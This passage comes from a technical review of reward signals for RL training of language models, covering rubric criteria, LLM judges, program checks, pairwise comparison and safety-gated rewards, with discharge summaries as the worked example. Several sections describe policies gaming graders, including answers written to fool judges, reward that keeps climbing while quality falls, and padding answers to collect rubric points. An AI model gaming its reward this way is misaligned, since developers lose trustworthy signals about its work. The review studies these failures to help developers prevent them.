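Liu and colleagues found that training on the average of two judges' scores worked less well than training with the better judge alone. The HealthBench score was 29.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 33.8% with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 30.7% with the average of the two. It rose to 34.7% when the researchers also excluded answers on which the judges disagreed by more than 30% of the rating scale. They did this by giving each disputed answer the average reward of the others in its group, so that GRPO neither encouraged nor discouraged it.

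The best version also gives more weight to more confident judges. Each judge assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 5, and its average rating gets a weight of 1/(1 + V), where V is the variance of those ratings. Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 4 and another splits it evenly between 2 and 4. The second judge has an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of one half. The combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5 = 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

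This weighting and the exclusion rule together reached 36.4% with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, compared with 33.9% for the best single judge. Because GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, the researchers had the answers regraded by GLM-5.3-Flash, which was not used in training, and the policy still came first by 2.3 points.

The gain may be fragile. In a test on half of HealthBench, the score was 33.1% with no answers excluded, 36.5% when answers with more than 30% disagreement were excluded, and only 23.5% when the threshold was 25%. Such a large drop from a small change suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. The HealthBench confidence intervals don't capture this because they reflect only variation between requests.

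Excluding disputed answers also discards some correct criticism. One rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. An answer argued that overriding the refusal could be justified, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while a newer DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. Excluding this answer keeps the policy from earning a reward for it, but also removes the penalty that DeepSeek alone would have given. In four runs with this pair of judges, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the excluded answers.

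### Changing the criteria during training

Developers can add missing criteria once they see what the policy is doing. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a next step and cite two 2025 projects, Online Rubrics Elicitation and DR Tulu, which argue that a rubric written in advance can miss failures that emerge during training. Online Rubrics Elicitation finds new criteria by comparing pairs of answers. For instance, if a policy started adding a history of Bitcoin to every blockchain explanation, comparing one of these with a shorter answer could reveal the problem, and a new criterion could penalise it. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether such updates would have prevented the decline in their experiment.

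*Rubric Curriculum RL* instead introduces criteria on a fixed schedule. Story-writing models trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. The method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest gets half of the total weight, and the older ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria each older one gets 1/8.

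A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of answers on each active criterion. An answer's reward is the weighted share of the other answers it beats. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so with 13 criteria each request takes 28 × 13 = 364 comparisons.

The researchers also tested the schedule and the pairwise comparisons separately. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to those of the untrained Qwen3-4B.

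| Criteria | Each answer scored separately | Answers compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Added gradually | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from comparing answers in pairs. Adding the criteria gradually raised the pairwise result by 4.3 points on this benchmark but by only 1.1 on another. On that second benchmark, win rates ranged from 51.4% to 72.1% across three other orderings of the criteria, so the order made a far bigger difference than the average benefit of adding them gradually.

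The schedule seems more useful for medical answers. On the HealthBench criteria that several physicians had validated, the full method improved the score by 25.4%, the schedule alone by 23.9%, and an ordinary fixed rubric by 7.5%. But the researchers based their 13 training criteria on HealthBench's own rubrics, so the gain over the untrained model would probably be smaller on a test whose rubrics they hadn't used.

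Human readers also liked the stories better. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time overall. They were unanimous on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. This is good evidence that training on written criteria can improve writing in ways that people notice. But the annotators compared the stories only with the untrained model's, so we can't tell from their preferences whether changing the criteria worked better than keeping them fixed.

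## Which reward signal suits which task?

Suppose a hospital wants a model to turn discharge letters into plain-language summaries for patients. One letter says that the patient had pneumonia and should take 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day for five days, and that the chest X-ray showed a small shadow, so the patient needs another X-ray in six weeks. A good summary must give the right dose, stay under 300 words, add no diagnosis that isn't in the letter, and sound calm without giving false hope about the shadow.

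A program can check two of those four requirements, but no program can grade the whole summary. A developer who treats the task as "medical writing" and uses one judge for everything loses the exact check on the dose, while rewarding only what a program can check leaves the tone uncontrolled. It therefore makes more sense to choose a reward signal for each criterion than for each domain.

| Criterion | Signal | What the grader sees |
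|---|---|---|
| Every dose matches the letter | Program | Doses from the summary and from the letter |
| Under 300 words | Program | The summary |
| No added diagnosis | Judge | The summary and the letter |
| Calm, without false hope | Pairwise comparison | Two summaries and the letter |

A task's domain is a poor guide to which reward signal to use. Yin and colleagues found that training on chat with a preference reward model can improve a model's performance in mathematics about as much as training with a rule verifier.

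Developers can also split criteria too finely. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) recommends making each criterion the smallest unit that is still meaningful, because partial credit can otherwise reward confidently wrong answers. With separate criteria for "500 mg" and "three times a day", a summary that said 500 mg once a day would earn half the credit for a dose that undertreats the infection. The program should compare the drug, amount, frequency and duration together.

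### Programs that check values, not verdicts

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* chooses a reward signal for each criterion in questions about images. Some criteria carry a tag that names a checking program. For these, a language model extracts a value from the answer, and the program compares it with the correct value. The programs handle text, mathematical expressions, times, lists and positions in an image. Criteria without a tag go to a judge, which compares the answer with a written reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

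The program must check a value taken from the answer, not the extractor's verdict on that answer. Otherwise a developer could ask a model whether the dose is correct, get back "true", and have a program confirm that "true" equals "true". The check would look mechanical but depend entirely on the model's opinion.

For the discharge letter, the extractor would return "amoxicillin, 500 mg, three times a day, five days" from the summary, and the program would compare this with the letter's medication list. If the summary said only "take your antibiotics as prescribed", the extractor should return nothing and the criterion would fail. The extractor shouldn't see the correct dose, because it might copy that dose instead of reporting what the summary says. The program also needs to accept plain-language equivalents, such as "half a gram", or "one capsule" if each capsule contains 500 mg.

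Mehta and colleagues recommend writing the correct answer into factual criteria. This sounds like the opposite advice, but their criteria are for a judge. A judge has to decide whether the summary is right, so it needs the correct answer for comparison, whereas an extractor only has to report a value.

The judge that looks for added diagnoses therefore needs to see the letter. It could list every condition in the summary that the letter doesn't support, and the summary would fail if the judge listed any. A program would struggle with this because it would have to accept "chest infection" as a fair translation of pneumonia but flag "your lungs may never fully recover", which adds a medical claim without naming a disease. For tasks with many good answers, Chen and colleagues describe a similar method that counts an answer's errors instead of the criteria it meets.

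The judge's question should also be narrow. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), judges asked a compound question often focus on whichever part stands out most. For coding agents, the paper splits correctness into meeting the requirements, producing the right output format and showing no signs of errors. Judging any one alone gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and averaging all three gave 78.3%. Some of that gain may come simply from averaging more verdicts.

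### Does the program make a difference?

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* trained a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model on three sets of questions. The model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks before this training, 76.4 to 77.4 after ordinary RLVR, and 77.7 to 78.2 after the paper's new method, which led RLVR by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The new method also changes how the criteria combine into a reward, so this comparison can't isolate the benefit of choosing a grader for each criterion. For every run, the paper reports the checkpoint with the best average on those same benchmarks, which probably inflates both methods' scores.

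They audited the grader with and without the checking programs, using 250 deliberately bad answers of each of four types, but they didn't train a policy on a rubric with judges alone. The table shows how often the grader gave undeserved credit, in per cent.

| Type of bad answer | With programs | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses the question but gives no final answer | 11.5 | 15.1 |
| Off topic | 1.5 | 1.9 |
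| Wrong but plausible | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0 | 21.2 |

A test on ordinary answers would have missed the advantage, because the two versions were almost equally accurate on them, at 95.0% with programs and 95.3% without. The gaps in the table are modest, but they matter because a policy in training can repeat whatever earns undeserved credit.

One question asked which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The answer described "the main heat exchange vessel" at length but never said "boiler". The judge gave it full credit because the description fitted. The extractor found no named component, so the program gave the answer zero.

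A criterion checked by a program can still be gamed, because a language model has to extract the value that the program checks. Answers written to fool the grader earned undeserved credit on 21.4% of the program-checked criteria, and on 27.6% when the model could see the correct values.

### Turning preferences into multiple-choice questions

No program can check a summary for "calm without false hope", but developers can change the task into one a program can check. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) give the policy a request and two existing answers, one of which people or a model had preferred. The policy reasons about the answers and chooses A or B, and a program checks the letter. For the hospital, the policy would choose which of two summaries a nurse had preferred.

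The researchers compared the multiple-choice method with training on a reward model's scores, using the same number of samples and the same amount of compute. With a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the multiple-choice method averaged 40.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 37.5 for reward-model training. With an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, the averages were 31.3 and 29.0. For a model without built-in reasoning, the gain was only half a point. The benchmarks use different scales, and nearly half of the 14-billion-parameter model's average gain came from AlpacaEval. DPO on the same preferences reached only 33.8, so the preference data alone doesn't explain the gain.

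The method trains the policy to recognise good answers and relies on that skill carrying over to writing them. In early runs with only multiple-choice questions, the policy's answers became very short. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept some ordinary reward-model training, with a twentieth of the original prompts and a weight of 0.1. They don't report a run with only this reward-model training, so it's unclear how much it contributed.

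The conversion also discards how much better one answer is than the other, and why. The program can check exactly whether the model chose A or B, but the answer key is still somebody's preference. If the nurse preferred a summary because it was cheerful, the program marks that choice as correct even if the cheerfulness gave false hope.

### Extracting yes/no principles from feedback

Written feedback can supply some of the missing reasons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, start from a dataset in which up to three people wrote a paragraph about each answer. A language model turns each paragraph into principles with a yes or no, such as "code readability: no", and quotes the words that support each one. The researchers then train a reward model to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle. Its score is

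r = log P(yes) − log P(no).

A developer can name a new principle when scoring, so the same reward model could assess "calm tone" and "honesty about follow-up" separately, whereas an ordinary preference reward model gives one overall score.

This model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, two reward-model benchmarks. A Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data scored 78.5% and 68.9%. But the researchers gave their model the principle that best described each category of test question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every question, its scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%. Much of its lead therefore depends on having a suitable principle for each category.

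Training Qwen3-32B with a version of the reward model that reasons before scoring raised its Arena-Hard v2 score from 44.0% to 55.6%. The experiment didn't include a matching policy trained with the Bradley-Terry model, so the gain doesn't show that the principles beat ordinary preferences as a training reward.

Wang and colleagues kept only about 100,000 of the 1.2 million principles they extracted from what people wrote, or roughly 8%. They removed principles that an answer only partly met, which were 13.8% of the total, and all verdicts on overall helpfulness. They also removed any principle unless every other annotator had mentioned something similar.

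This filter removes individual quirks, but it can also remove a useful point that only one person noticed. Suppose three nurses review a summary that calls the shadow "nothing to worry about". All three mention the friendly tone, and only one notices that the sentence plays down the repeat X-ray. The filter would keep the comment about tone and discard the more important one about the X-ray.

### Stopping good tone from paying for a wrong dose

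The hospital still has to combine its four criteria into one reward. For example, it might need to score three summaries. Summary A is safe and short, with an acceptable tone. Summary B is safe but blunt, and runs to 320 words. Summary C has the best tone but lists 50 mg instead of 500 mg.

A simple method gives each criterion equal weight. Each summary's tone score is the share of the other two summaries that it beats, so the three scores are 0.5, 0 and 1.

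The alternative is to make safety a condition for any reward:

r = g × (0.4 + 0.2L + 0.4T).

Here g is 1 if the doses match and the summary adds no diagnosis, and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the summary is under 300 words, and 0 otherwise. T is the share of tone comparisons the summary wins against the other safe summaries.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses match | Yes | Yes | No |
| No added diagnosis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
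| Under 300 words | Yes | No | Yes |
| Place for tone | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Equal-weight reward | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| After GRPO | +1.07 | −1.34 | +0.27 |
| Reward with safety condition | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| After GRPO | +1.30 | −0.16 | −1.14 |

With equal weights, training encourages summary C, which has the wrong dose. Adding the safety condition makes training discourage C most strongly. In any group, an unsafe summary's reward can't be above the average, because it gets 0 and no reward is lower. This guarantee covers only the errors that the program and the judge catch.

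The constant 0.4 keeps a safe summary ahead of an unsafe one even if the safe one is too long and has a poor tone. Without the constant, B would also get 0 and tie with C. Length is not part of the safety condition because twenty extra words are much less harmful than a wrong dose.

Mehta and colleagues also separate required criteria from bonuses, but average the required ones and add a scaled bonus. With 19 required criteria, failing one lowers the average by 1/19, so a full bonus worth more than about 0.05 could make up for a wrong dose. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* is stricter than the formula above and gives no reward if an answer only partly meets two or more essential criteria.

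Comparing only the safe summaries also saves money. If five of the eight summaries are safe, there are 10 pairs to compare instead of 28. If only one is safe, there is nothing to compare it with, so the developer has to set its T to a fixed value such as 0.5.

Comparison suits tone because people can often notice a difference between two summaries that they can't define. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also recovered the intended order better by comparing than by scoring. But the winning summary can still be bad, since one will win even if they all call the shadow harmless. That fault is easy to name, so it would be safer to add "does not say or imply that the shadow is harmless" to the judge's criteria and use comparison only for the rest of tone.

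### Comparing the signals

Every source of reward has a weakness. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), human labels are expensive, AI labels and judges have biases, reward models are opaque, and RLVR can handle only a limited range of prompts. The table shows how these weaknesses apply to individual criteria.

| Signal | Use it when | Cost | Typical failure |
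|---|---|---|---|
| Rule verifier | A program can read the relevant value and the target is reliable | Writing and testing the program, then almost nothing per answer | Rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, or accepts nonsense that meets the rule |
| Reference-based judge | A reliable source exists but good answers vary in wording | At least one model call per answer | Credits what the answer only implies, and repeats any error in the source |
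| Rubric | People can name the requirements, and the developer needs to know which ones failed | Writing the criteria, then up to one call per criterion | Rewards longer answers that collect points, and ignores whatever the list omits |
| Preference reward model | Overall appeal matters and there are many human choices between similar answers | Collecting the choices and training the model, then one quick score per answer | Rewards habits such as length, and becomes unreliable on unfamiliar answers |
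| Pairwise comparison | People recognise the better answer but can't say why, or good answers tie on the rubric | The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size | Favours an answer for its position or length, and always picks a winner |

The price of a judge also matters, but an expensive judge isn't necessarily better for training. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained policies with various judges on medical, legal and financial rubrics, then had three frontier models grade the results. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three, cost $133.20 per 1,000 graded answers, while the open model Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45. Grading the 96,000 answers in a training run would cost about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma.

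On a mixed set of HealthBench questions, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.45 after training with Gemma 4 26B and 0.46 with the much more expensive Grok 4.20. It scored only 0.37 with GPT-OSS-20B, which cost $0.08 per 1,000 answers. Yet GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the frontier models more often than Grok did. Nobody trained a policy with the frontier models, so the study doesn't show whether they are worth the price.

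Checking how often a judge agrees with a better one helps rule out very weak judges, but it can't replace a trial training run. On the harder HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B agreed with the frontier models about equally well, with an F1 of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies, while training with Qwen3-8B made the policy worse.

### Checks before and during training

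Before training, the developer should have the judge score answers known to be bad. Mehta and colleagues take an answer that the judge has graded correctly, edit it so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. For the hospital, the edit might change 500 mg to 50 mg, add "you also have asthma", or replace the dose with "take your antibiotics as prescribed", which omits a needed detail just as the answer that never said "boiler" did.

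The same test can expose a badly worded criterion. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation. The judge's verdicts were correct once the criterion defined alliteration as repeated stressed consonant sounds at the start of words.

Developers should count false passes separately from false failures, because overall agreement doesn't distinguish them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical data, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 37.1% of criteria and wrongly rejected only 1.0%, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and wrongly rejected 3.2%. A judge like Qwen3-30B-A3B would accept many added diagnoses.

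During training, a judge that doesn't provide the reward should regularly grade a fixed set of requests to check whether the policy is still improving. The reward alone can't show this because it can keep rising after the policy has stopped improving, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge. The separate judge should come from a different model family, since Chen and colleagues report that judges favour answers from their own family even on objective criteria.

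A second comparison should leave out the rubric. The hospital could show judges, and some patients and nurses, a summary from before training and one from the current policy, and ask which they would rather give to a patient. If the rubric score rises while people prefer the older summaries, the rubric probably omits something. A stronger training judge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Overall answer quality, which judges rated from 1 to 7 without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points after medical training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

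A rubric that mostly rewards including things can lead to longer answers with more claims, and answer length is the easiest sign of this to monitor. The hospital's word limit would hide part of the effect, because a policy could fit more claims into 299 words, so claims are worth counting too.

The multiple-choice experiments suggest that a sudden fall in length deserves the same attention. A calm 40-word summary with the right dose could meet all four of the hospital's criteria without mentioning the repeat X-ray, because none of them requires it.
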